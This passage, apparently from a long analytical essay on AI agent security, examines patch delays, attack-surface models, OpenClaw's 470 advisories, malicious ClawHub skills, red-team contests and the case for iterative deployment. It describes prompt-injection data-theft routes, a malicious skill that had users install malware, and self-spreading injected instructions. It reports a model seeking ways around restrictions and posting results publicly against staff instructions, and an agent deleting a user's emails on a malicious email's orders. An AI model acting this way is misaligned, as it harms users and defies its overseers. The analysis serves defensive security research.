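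Later counts don't show whether operators eventually installed the fixes. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found 63,070 live instances on March 31, after a sharp fall from February's peak. This is more than SecurityScorecard had found near the peak, so the two companies must count differently. An instance may also disappear from a scan because its owner put it behind a firewall without patching it. The firewall protects it from strangers who scan the internet, but perhaps not from a malicious link.

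The second premise of the case for staging, that fixes spread slowly, looks right for self-hosted agents. Their operators sometimes also have to wait for the vendor, as Langflow's did when the first "fixed" version was still vulnerable. The premise as stated is wrong for fully hosted agents, though their users may be exposed for just as long if the vendor is slow to produce a fix.

Connectors are add-ons that let an agent use a calendar, a database or a payment service. Outside developers write many of them, often using libraries that other people maintain, so a fix may have to pass through several developers before it reaches users. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information*, point out that library maintainers often repair a flaw without telling the developers whose projects depend on the library. Those developers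 may then see no reason to update quickly.

Older software gives some idea of the delays. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. Patches for the same flaw came out a median of 11 days apart in the two programs, and up to 118 days apart. They also cite a median delay of 30 to 40 weeks for fixes to Android's kernel and device drivers, which phone manufacturers have to pass on.

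The more connectors an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one is out of date, and an attacker may need only one. If an agent has ten connectors and each has a 90% chance of being up to date, the chance that all ten are is 0.9^10, or about 35%. This assumes that the connectors are updated independently. If the operator updates them all on the same day, all ten are much more likely to be up to date.

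### Why prompt injection doesn't fit the curve

A patch adoption curve only works if every system is either patched or unpatched. But no system can be fully patched against prompt injection, because a new filter or a retrained model only makes the attack succeed less often.

Let *u* be the share of agents without the new defense, *p* the attack's success rate against them, and *q* its success rate against agents that have it. The average success rate is then

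*u* × *p* + (1 − *u*) × *q*.

As the defense spreads, *u* falls to zero and the average falls to *q*. With an ordinary patch, *q* is zero, so exposure eventually ends. With prompt injection, exposure continues at a lower level for as long as people use the agent.

Even a fix that reaches every agent the same afternoon, a perfect result by the standards of patching, can leave those agents vulnerable. If a vendor cuts the attack success rate *q* from 20% to 2%, an agent that then faces 100 independent attacks still has an 87% chance of falling for at least one (1 − 0.98^100). The vendor also measured *q* only against the attacks it knew about, so the rate can rise again if attackers find better wording, even with the defense still in place.

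Vendors can sometimes patch part of a prompt-injection attack with an ordinary code change. For example, a vendor can block the automatic image fetching that EchoLeak relied on, and the block either works or doesn't. The model is still as easy to trick, but an attacker can do one less thing with it. A vendor that announces a fix for prompt injection should therefore say whether it blocked a step like this or lowered the attack's success rate, because users can rely much more on the first kind of fix.

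### Would automatic updates solve the problem?

Automatic updates help a great deal with ordinary flaws. In the Windows Update study, the share of users with every previous patch rose from under 5% to 90% after Microsoft turned automatic updates on by default. Nappa and colleagues found a smaller benefit across their ten programs. Half of the vulnerable computers had the fix after 27 days with silent updates and after 41 days with manual ones. Developers of self-hosted agents need a good reason to leave updates to the operators.

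The usual reason for delaying updates is that they break things. Dumitraș (2015), one of Nappa's co-authors, describes a conflict between fixing flaws before attackers can use them and not disrupting software that depends on the old version. *Software Updates Strategies a Quantitative Evaluation against Advanced Persistent Threats* compares prompt updating with delays of one to seven months, using 350 campaigns by sophisticated attackers between 2008 and 2020. Most of the campaigns used publicly known flaws, so even organizations facing such attackers have reason to avoid long delays.

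With agents, a bad update can be harder to spot. A retrained model may handle a company's invoices slightly differently, or a stricter filter may reject some of them as suspicious, without any error message. Developers who build on somebody else's model therefore often pin it, which means they keep using one dated version until they have tested the next. Pinning is sensible, but it also delays retraining that makes the model harder to fool. Even fixes to a hosted model can therefore reach users late if its vendor keeps old versions available.

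Vendors can reduce the incentive to pin versions by releasing security fixes separately from other changes. The Apache data suggest that organizations would install such fixes sooner. Separating fixes is harder with a model, since retraining can change other behavior too, but a vendor can repair a connector or block a data route without releasing a new model.

Automatic installation also doesn't help if the fix is faulty. The first fix for Log4j was incomplete, and according to *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), 18,560 software packages had to update twice. An automatic system would have installed the incomplete version quickly and reported those packages as patched.

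Finally, attackers can use the patch itself to work out an attack, as the PaperCut operator did, and attacks tend to increase once a flaw is public. Anyone who hasn't updated by then may be in more danger than before the patch came out. When two products share the flawed code, fixing one can also endanger users of the other, who have no patch to install yet. Adobe once fixed a flaw in Flash six days before fixing it in Reader, which gave attackers time to study the Flash patch and attack Reader.

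This makes it risky to release a fix in stages. Vendors often send an update to a small share of users first, to catch faults before they affect everybody. If a vendor sends a security fix to 10% of its users and waits a week, the other 90% are exposed for that week to anyone who gets a copy and compares it with the old version. A vendor that hosts its agent can test a fix on part of its traffic without handing out the code, so it can be more careful. For software that users install themselves, a serious flaw may leave time for only a few hours of testing on a small group.

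## How new features enlarge the attack surface

Vendors keep adding features while users are still installing the last fix. The case for staged release rests on the assumption that every feature gives attackers new openings, including some that nobody has examined. That is true almost by definition, but it is harder to say how much risk each feature adds and whether the risk grows in proportion to the number of features.

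### Counting openings rather than flaws

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a system by their opportunities for attack instead of by their bugs or vulnerability reports. To try this on seven versions of Windows, they listed twenty features that attackers had often used, such as open network connections and guest accounts, weighted each by expert judgment and added up the results.

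Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, wanted a method that didn't need an expert to draw up the list. They define an attack surface as three sets:

- entry and exit points, the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send data out
- channels, such as network connections, through which an attacker can reach that code
- untrusted data items, such as files and cookies, which persist and which both the system and an attacker can use

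One system has a larger attack surface than another if it has everything in the other's three sets plus at least one more item, so a version that only adds features always has a larger surface. Manadhata and Wing prove that, all else being equal, the larger system allows every potential attack that the smaller one allows, and some others. They count any run of the system in which data enters or leaves as a potential attack, whether or not it does harm, so the theorem does not show whether anyone can exploit the added features. New versions can also shrink the surface by removing or restricting things. By Howard and colleagues' measure, Windows 2000 had a smaller surface than the older Windows NT, and Windows Server 2003 had the smallest of all seven.

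Openings also differ in how much they matter, so Manadhata and Wing weight each one:

contribution = damage potential / effort.

For code, the damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker must get first. Suppose an analyst scores both from 1 to 5 and divides damage by effort to get the code's contribution to the attack surface. A tool that runs commands on the user's computer scores 5 for damage. If only the owner can reach it, the effort is also 5, so the tool contributes 1. If the developer then connects it to a group chat where anyone can give it orders, the effort falls to 1 and the contribution rises to 5, although the tool's code hasn't changed.

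An agent's attack surface is separate from the number of known flaws and the number of exposed machines. Patching a flaw in the agent's email tool leaves the surface unchanged, because the tool still reads email from strangers. Putting a thousand more copies of the agent online exposes a thousand more machines but doesn't change the surface of any of them. Connecting the agent to a calendar enlarges the surface, even if nobody ever finds a flaw in the connection.

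### A few browser features carried much of the risk

Web browsers went through a similar expansion before agents did. Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017), in *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, examined 74 standards that give websites extra abilities in the browser. They measured each standard's benefit by how many sites needed it for something a user would notice, and its security risk by past CVEs, lines of code and published academic attacks.

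The researchers then built a browser extension that could switch the features off. Blocking 15 of the 74 standards avoided 52.0% of the code paths related to past CVEs, and 94.7% of the websites they measured still worked. On average, a blocked standard accounted for about four times as many of those code paths as one of the other 59.

The 52.0% figure probably overstates the method's benefit slightly. Past CVEs were part of the cost measure, so the standards that scored badly on it were bound to account for many past CVEs. A stricter test would count the flaws found afterwards. The breakage also matters, since 5.3% of sites, or about one in nineteen, broke. Even so, a developer who knows which features people use can remove a lot of exposure with little disruption, and the developer of a hosted agent can get that information from its logs.

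Flaws in a new feature may not surface until years after launch. In the releases that Clark and colleagues studied, the first flaw found was usually in older code, and the feature behind Log4Shell was eight years old when its flaw became public. A first year without reported flaws is therefore weak evidence that a feature is safe.

### Why agent features multiply

Agent tools that each look acceptable can be dangerous in combination, whereas a single browser feature can often be dangerous on its own. Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, applies the idea to OpenClaw, which has all three abilities.

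An attacker can steal data by prompt injection only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send data out. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the agent. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all three conditions are met, prompt injection becomes a way around authorization. A stranger who could never log in to the user's files can have the agent send those files out.

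A route for stealing data through an agent consists of one tool that brings in the attacker's instructions, one that holds private data and one that sends the data out. The same tool can fill more than one role. If *U* tools bring in untrusted content, *P* tools hold private data and *O* tools can send data out, there are *U* × *P* × *O* routes.

| Tool added | Abilities it brings | *P* | *U* | *O* | Theft routes |
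|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes | Private data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| News feed | Untrusted content | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Calendar that accepts outside invitations | Private data, untrusted content | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat, sending only | Outward channel | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Email | All three | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Web browser, not logged in anywhere | Untrusted content, outward channel | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
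| Cloud drive that can share the user's files | Private data, outward channel | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

The chat tool holds no data and reads nothing, but adding it creates four ways to steal data through the agent, where there were none before. A reviewer who assessed the first four tools one by one could reasonably have approved them all. Email creates a way to steal data on its own because it has all three abilities. The browser counts as an outward channel because a web address can carry data to the server that receives it, which is how EchoLeak would have worked.

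The number of routes is more a measure of how much there is to test than of how dangerous an agent is. An agent with 64 routes isn't 64 times as dangerous as an agent with one, because some routes are much easier to exploit than others, and a model that follows an attacker's instructions in an email will often follow the same ones on a web page. The number of routes also grows much faster than the number of tools, since doubling *P*, *U* and *O* multiplies it by eight.

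The same arithmetic applies when a developer removes tools. Removing access to the private notes leaves 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 routes, whereas blocking all four outward tools leaves none. But the trifecta covers only data theft, and an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete files can do harm without an outward channel.

In Manadhata and Wing's model, code is an indirect entry point if it receives outside data through other code. A programmer decides which parts of ordinary software pass data to which others, but in an agent, every tool's results go into the same text, and the language model uses that text to choose how to call the other tools. So once one tool reads untrusted content, nearly all the others become indirect entry points.

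### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw on November 24, 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It ran on a Mac, accepted commands through WhatsApp and had no plugins or marketplace. On January 29, 2026 it got its present name and gained a system for add-on "skills", a marketplace called ClawHub and support for several models and messaging services. Within four days, according to Li and colleagues, more than 60,000 people had starred it on GitHub, which is roughly like bookmarking it.

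The first security advisories in the main count came two days after the renaming. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified all 470 that people filed between January 31 and April 15. They describe three waves:

| Period | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 150 | 12.5 |
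| March 1 to April 15 | 247 | 5.4 |

The first wave was a coordinated audit. The second began while the maintainers were still merging fixes from the first. Sorted by the part of OpenClaw that contained the flaw, the advisories break down like this:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
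| Filter that decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container meant to confine the agent | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

OpenClaw's messaging connections are the clearest case of features adding openings. It supported 15 services, each with its own adapter and its own code for checking who could give the agent orders. Thirteen advisories describe the same mistake, in which the adapter checked a name that users could change. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, if an owner allowed only "alice", anyone could command the agent by changing their display name to "alice". On Telegram, if a trusted contact gave up a username, whoever claimed it next would inherit the access.

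The developers knew about this behavior, because the Telegram adapter had an automated test confirming that people could get in by username. The fix kept the test but reversed the expected result. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all thirteen flaws. If so, much of the risk of adding a messaging service came from writing the security check again each time.

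Other flaws became serious only in combination. Suwansathit and colleagues connect three advisories, none rated critical, into a complete path from a model's tool call to commands on the user's computer. One weakness was a tool that accepted any gateway address, so an agent tricked into supplying an attacker's address would connect to it and send it the login token. Fixing each part separately can leave other combinations exploitable, because each part still has its own rules for what to trust.

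Only 11 advisories concern the text the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. That count is a poor measure of the danger, because an advisory usually describes a flaw that a programmer can repair, and the model's general tendency to follow instructions in text from strangers doesn't get its own advisory. Four of the 11 describe specific mistakes, such as copying the description of a Slack channel into the agent's instructions.

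Other counts for OpenClaw are much lower. Li and colleagues report more than 100 tracked advisories and more than 10 published CVEs by April. Pirch and colleagues report more than 100 CVEs in May, five of them critical, while Suwansathit and colleagues report nine critical advisories in the gateway and the container alone. Many advisories never get a CVE number, and trackers differ in what they include. Li and colleagues describe nine new tracker entries between March 18 and 21 as the peak burst of disclosures, whereas the larger count averages about 21 every four days in the third wave.

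### Skills and connectors

A skill is mostly written instructions that tell an agent how to do something, sometimes with programs attached. OpenClaw puts these instructions into the text the model reads and trusts them as if the owner had written them. ClawHub had no signatures or other checks to show whether anyone had tampered with a skill.

One malicious skill on ClawHub supposedly fetched data from Yahoo Finance. Its instructions required the user to install a helper program first, and the agent passed this on. On Windows, the helper was a download from the attacker's GitHub page, and on a Mac it was a command that fetched a script from the attacker's server. The skill itself contained no malicious program for a scanner to find, and OpenClaw's command filter didn't help because the user ran the program rather than the agent.

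Li and colleagues report that the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on the ClawHub marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Later reports on the same campaign, known as ClawHavoc, raised the total to 1,184. That total is not a share of the original 2,857 skills, because ClawHub was growing and the investigation had widened. It would be less than 2% of the 67,453 submissions that a later study covered.

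*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that the later study ran three scanning tools over the submissions. Only one of the three flagged more than 80% of the skills that any of them flagged as malicious, and all three flagged just 0.69%. A researcher who counted only skills flagged by all three would therefore report about seven of every 1,000 that at least one flagged. False alarms probably explain some of the disagreement, but the tools also look for different things. One mainly searches for attached malware, while another is designed to interpret the instructions.

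Qi and colleagues cite a broader study of 31,132 skills, in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. The most common kinds could leak data (13.3%) or give a skill more privileges than it should have (11.8%). A vulnerable skill isn't necessarily malicious, because its author may just have been careless. Even better scanning tools won't be able to fully predict what a skill will do. As Pirch and colleagues explain, the model decides which tools to use while it is running, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the task and whatever else the model has read.

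Connectors have produced serious flaws too. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Qi and colleagues list two critical CVEs from 2025 as flaws in OpenClaw, but both belong to MCP tools:

| CVE | Product | Published | Days before OpenClaw's first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49596 | MCP Inspector, before version 0.14.1 | June 13, 2025 | 164 |
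| CVE-2025-6514 | mcp-remote, versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | July 9, 2025 | 138 |

The product and date in the first row come from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-49596* (2025). MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, accepted commands without checking who had sent them. The second row follows MITRE's official CVE record, *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), in which a program that connects to an untrusted MCP server can end up running the server's commands. Connecting to the wrong server is enough to put the user's computer at risk, even if the server doesn't manipulate the model.

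OpenClaw had many flaws of its own, such as CVE-2026-25253, a crafted-link vulnerability that its January 29 release fixed. But anyone who relied on the two misattributed CVEs would place OpenClaw's first critical flaws before the program existed.

### From hundreds of exposed installations to 63,070

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations differ even more than counts of its flaws. Zheng and colleagues cite the journalist Brian Krebs, who reported in March 2026 that hundreds of administration pages were leaking passwords and keys. Qi and colleagues say scans found more than 900 gateways without authentication. SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 instances in February, and Censys counted 63,070 at the end of March.

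Only the last two figures can be traced to a named organization's own scan. The other two are second-hand, and Qi and colleagues date theirs to around January, before most of OpenClaw's growth. The figures also use different definitions, so all four could be roughly right. Many of the control panels SecurityScorecard counted may have asked for a password. A gateway without authentication is worse, and a page that is already leaking keys is worse still.

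Some of the exposure was outside OpenClaw. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched on January 28, and within days a badly configured database had exposed the records of more than 32,000 agents, including private messages and keys to other services. Installing every OpenClaw update would not have protected those keys.

### Danger or attention?

All these counts may be skewed because researchers find flaws where they look. OpenClaw gained new features and sudden fame in the same week, so either could have caused the surge in advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues say OpenClaw was an unusually visible target for researchers and had no mature process for handling their reports at the time.

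Suppose researchers find 5% of the 1,000 flaws in one agent and half of the 200 flaws in a more famous one. The famous agent gets 100 advisories and the other gets 50, so the famous agent looks twice as bad even though it has one-fifth as many flaws.

Several details of the OpenClaw count fit the objection. The name-checking flaw on Nextcloud Talk had been present through several releases before anyone reported it, so the report's date reflects when somebody looked rather than when the danger began. Once someone had found the flaw in one adapter, checking the other 14 was easy. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the command filter had the most, with 46. By April, the gateway and the messaging connections each had over 40 more than the filter. Researchers may have moved on to other parts, though new code may also have added flaws.

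Attention alone can't explain the reported flaws, because researchers can only report flaws that exist. The adapters with the name-checking flaw let in people they should have kept out. Qi and colleagues report that criminals quickly adapted several families of password-stealing malware to search the places where OpenClaw stored its keys.

Test attacks on a single product provide better evidence, since they don't depend on how famous it is. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on a live OpenClaw installation, attacks initially succeeded 24.6% of the time. Tampering first with any one of the agent's skills, stored identity or memory raised the rate to between 64% and 74%. A simple chatbot can do without skills and memory, so the increase comes close to measuring the risk these features add. However, the rates depend on which attacks the testers chose, and the higher ones apply only if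 an attacker has already managed the tampering.

An agent with fewer features isn't necessarily safe. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including one built to be minimal and one built for security, and both of these still mixed trusted and untrusted text. Removing features gives attackers fewer ways in, but it doesn't separate trusted from untrusted text in the features that remain.

Advisory counts depend both on how many flaws the software has and on how hard researchers look for them. Separating the two first requires knowing what share of the flaws researchers have found. To estimate that share, two teams could audit the same version independently. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has then found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. The true number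 is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

Running such an audit before and after a new feature is added, for the same number of hours each time, would show how many flaws the feature introduced. The code's history could show when each flaw appeared, which matters more here than when the advisory was published. To measure actual attacks, a security company could run two sets of decoys that differ only in whether the feature is switched on. VulnCheck already runs decoys for Langflow, so it would only need a second set of servers to make this comparison.

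## Does early exposure harden defenses?

Attackers can probe every new feature, and a developer could treat their attempts as useful tests. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is the main statement of this view. OpenAI releases steadily more capable systems and uses what happens to each one to make the next safer, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

The policy depends on a claim about how AI develops. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, in which case developers would learn little about the dangerous system from the early ones. It cites its initial decision to withhold the language model GPT-2 as an example of that thinking. It now expects continuous progress, so that developers can learn much about the next system from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

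The strongest argument for early exposure is that a company that delays a release still faces attackers, but later, when its agent is more capable, users trust the agent with more, and its staff have never handled a real attack. OpenAI can also cite its own experience with GPT-3. About two years after opening the model to developers in June 2020, it wrote that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have, and that the misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

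Applied to attacks on agents, the argument needs four premises:

1. Public use finds flaws that private testing misses.
2. Finding flaws depletes them, so fewer remain for attackers.
3. Defenders learn more from early attacks than attackers do.
4. Early harm is small and reversible.

OpenAI says it may limit the exposure of riskier models by restricting them to trusted users or controlled settings, or by releasing only tools they have made. In July 2026, it described iterative deployment as starting conservatively and improving from real-world use. This was its explanation for why the cyber safeguards on its model GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards. This approach is close to staged release, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the first stage has to be open to the public.

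### What outsiders find

Companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of these bug bounties for the browsers Chrome and Firefox. Bounty hunters found 28% of the flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's, for just under $600,000 per browser. Both browsers had skilled security teams, so outsiders were clearly finding flaws that the staff had not yet found.

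*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) reports that in 35 bounty programs, each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws, and new people found flaws that the previous ones had missed. This suggests that a company gains more from adding testers than from keeping the same ones at work longer.

The same seems to be true of agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition on the Arena, a website run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants competed for money by trying to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. In one, a participant got an AI medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

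Only about 3.3% of attempts succeeded. But when Zou and colleagues reused the best attacks against 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

However, the participants were attacking simulated tools and a fictional patient. The competition shows that a company can have a crowd of outsiders find many flaws without releasing the agent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 such contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and over $1 million in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports another $300,000 in prizes for a new version aimed at agents. These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models.

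A large number of ordinary users is also a poor substitute for a smaller number of people trying to break a system. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants for its November 2026 contest, of whom 1,179 broke a model. Since about three-quarters of the people who were trying to break a model failed, even a million users asking an agent to book flights won't find many vulnerabilities, except by accident.

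Ordinary use can reveal problems that internal tests miss. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the August 2025 announcement of a browser agent, argues that internal tests cannot reproduce the variety of people's requests or the ways malicious content appears on real websites. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work on one task for very long periods took unwanted actions that no existing test had caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

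This is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, so it isn't evidence that the use has to be public, and no attacker was involved. OpenAI credits limited access and monitoring with letting it catch the problems in time.

Early exposure to outsiders and to real use therefore does harden defenses, but there is little evidence that public release in particular does. The well-known prompt-injection flaws in Copilot, Gemini CLI, Comet and Cowork don't add to that evidence, because researchers rather than criminals found them. Some of those researchers could get the product only once it was public, but a company could have invited them to test it a month earlier.

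### Does finding flaws use them up?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) doubted that early exposure hardens defenses. He took flaws from ICAT, a US government database, and checked whether people found fewer of them as the software got older, both across all the programs and in individual operating systems such as Windows NT 4.0. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. If so many flaws remain that removing some makes no visible difference, attackers who lose one can easily find another.

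Rescorla also argued that finding a flaw has a cost, because disclosure lets attackers exploit everyone who is slow to patch. Let *A* be the harm attackers do with a flaw while only they know about it, *B* the harm after it becomes public, and *p* the chance that attackers would have found it on their own. If a well-meaning researcher discloses the flaw, society suffers *B*. If the researcher never looks, society suffers *A* + *B* with probability *p*. In this simplified version of the model, looking for flaws is worthwhile only if

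*p* × (*A* + *B*) > *B*.

If *A* is $1 million and *B* is $4 million, *p* has to be above 80%. For ordinary software, *p* may be far lower. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a year.

Agents change both sides of the inequality. A vendor that hosts its agent can fix every copy at once, so *B* may be close to zero. For prompt injection, *p* is probably high, because attacks that work on one model often work on others, as Zou and colleagues found. Rescorla's argument is therefore weak for hosted agents but stronger for self-hosted ones like OpenClaw, whose operators can take weeks to install a fix.

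Ozment and Schechter (2006) had better data on depletion. Vulnerability databases are often wrong about which version first contained a flaw, so for *Milk or Wine* they traced 140 flaws through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. They covered 15 versions over seven and a half years. They found that 62% of the flaws were already in the first version studied, and 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since that first one.

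People reported fewer of those original flaws over time. The decline was statistically significant but slow. The median original flaw survived at least 2.6 years after the start of the study.

Reports can also decline because people stop looking. Maillart and colleagues found that the chance of finding a flaw in a bounty program fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so by month ten it was about 40% of its month-one level. They attribute part of this to researchers leaving for newer programs. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws in OpenBSD, so some of the decline they found may have the same cause.

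Even if depletion is real, it requires code to stay the same for long enough, and models change too often. OpenAI published the system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later, on November 17. At that rate, a company would release about twelve more models in the 2.6 years that the median OpenBSD flaw survived. Retraining can also change any part of a model's behavior, so models have no equivalent of the 61% of OpenBSD that nobody changed.

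The collection of known attacks is what lasts from one model to the next, and a company can use it to train and test every later model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that one class of attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This result shows hardening, but only against attacks OpenAI already knew about.

New abilities counteract hardening by introducing new kinds of failure. OpenAI's long-running model looked for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, so testing those models could not have revealed some of its failures. The software around the model, such as connectors and permission checks, is more like OpenBSD and may well become more secure with age if its developers leave it alone.

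### Who learns more

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that public disclosure of a software flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day, the average wait is 50 days, and raising the chance to 5% cuts the wait to 20 days.

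Attackers also responded to disclosure. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on decoy machines before and after flaws became public. On average, secret flaws attracted fewer attacks than flaws that were public and patched. When a patch revealed a previously undisclosed flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined.

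Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used records of attacks on companies' networks to compare flaws that researchers had published in full with flaws reported through limited channels. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, they report that full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target companies, but did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was bigger when many flaws were being reported at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of defenders who are already busy.

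Researchers may choose full disclosure for different kinds of flaws, which would explain some of the difference. Still, the studies are consistent with each other. Publicity speeds up both attacks and fixes, and whether users end up safer depends on whether the fix reaches them before the earlier attacks do.

Prompt injection is harder to fix, and adaptive attacks, which attackers adjust to the defense they face, have defeated most published defenses against it.

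Releasing an agent also differs from publishing a flaw because attackers who find a flaw in the agent don't have to tell the vendor. They can usually see whether an attack worked, while the vendor has to notice it among millions of normal sessions. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed using different methods, and the vendor detects 5% of the successes. The vendor then knows only one of the attackers' 20 working methods. It can also study failed attempts, but only those its filters recognize, and most of these will be familiar.

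Private testing doesn't have this problem. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red, its automated attacker, separate from the models it releases so that criminals cannot use what it has learned. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, but to stop developers from training on them. So the third premise is more convincing for tests that only the defenders can see than for public attacks. It could still be true of public attacks on a hosted agent with very good monitoring, but no one can check that unless vendors publish how many successful attacks they detect.

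### Millions of users within weeks

Under the fourth premise, an early agent has few users, but new agents don't always start small. OpenAI released GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide on October 7, 2026, with one version for paying customers and another for everyone else. An agent added to a product of that size can have millions of users on its first day.

In a hypothetical example, an agent grows from 1,000 users to 5 million in six weeks, and each month one user in 100 has an agent that reads a malicious instruction.

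| | Users | Malicious instructions read per month | Attack success rate | Successful attacks per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,000 | 10 | 11.2% | About 1 |
| Six weeks later | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.3% | 150 |

The success rates are real and come from Anthropic's tests of its browser agent in 2025 and 2026. Although the second rate is 37 times lower, there are more than 100 times as many victims. To keep harm at the pilot's level, the developer would have to cut the pilot's success rate 5,000-fold, to about 0.002%.

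Even this is optimistic, because a larger audience gives attackers more reason to write malicious instructions. The pilot would also have taught the developer little, because it would have seen only about one successful attack a month. Six weeks is less than the 75 days between OpenAI's two system cards, so a developer working at that pace would have no new model during the expansion and would have to rely on filters and restrictions.

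Some of the harm is hard to undo. In one of Anthropic's tests, the agent followed instructions in a malicious email and deleted the user's emails without asking. A user might recover deleted emails, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can take back a leaked file.

In one harmless example, OpenAI's long-running model posted its results publicly on GitHub, although staff had told it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already copied the method and went on to set records with it. Closing the post would have been just as useless if it had contained customer data.

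Attacks that spread from one agent to another could make early harm even larger. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes simulations in which OpenAI's testers found instructions that made an agent copy them into emails, files and chat messages. This secondhand account of simulated attacks isn't evidence that such attacks are happening, but a small pilot would be a bad way to test whether they are.

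If each hijacked agent passes the attacker's instructions to *k* other agents, and each of those follows them with probability *q*, the attack grows when *k* × *q* is more than 1. At a *q* of 2.87%, roughly what OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Sol, *k* has to be at least 35. A thousand scattered testers will rarely have agents that write to 35 others, but a large company that gives an agent to every employee easily could. An attack that died out in the pilot might therefore spread after the full release.

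Developers can reduce early harm through staged release. Anthropic limited its pilot to 1,000 users, blocked financial websites, had the agent ask before risky actions by default, and wanted testers whose work was not sensitive. These restrictions made it fairly safe to assume that early harm would be small. That assumption would not be safe for a new agent launched to everyone at once with access to their email and bank accounts.

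### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic's browser agent should be a good test of whether early exposure works, because it went from a pilot to general release in about a year and Anthropic published attack rates along the way. The best-known result, a fall in attack success from 23.6% to 11.2%, came from Anthropic's own testing, before the pilot's 1,000 users had contributed anything. Anthropic's testers ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, first without the new safeguards and then with them, and the company published the results in the announcement that opened the pilot.

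Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

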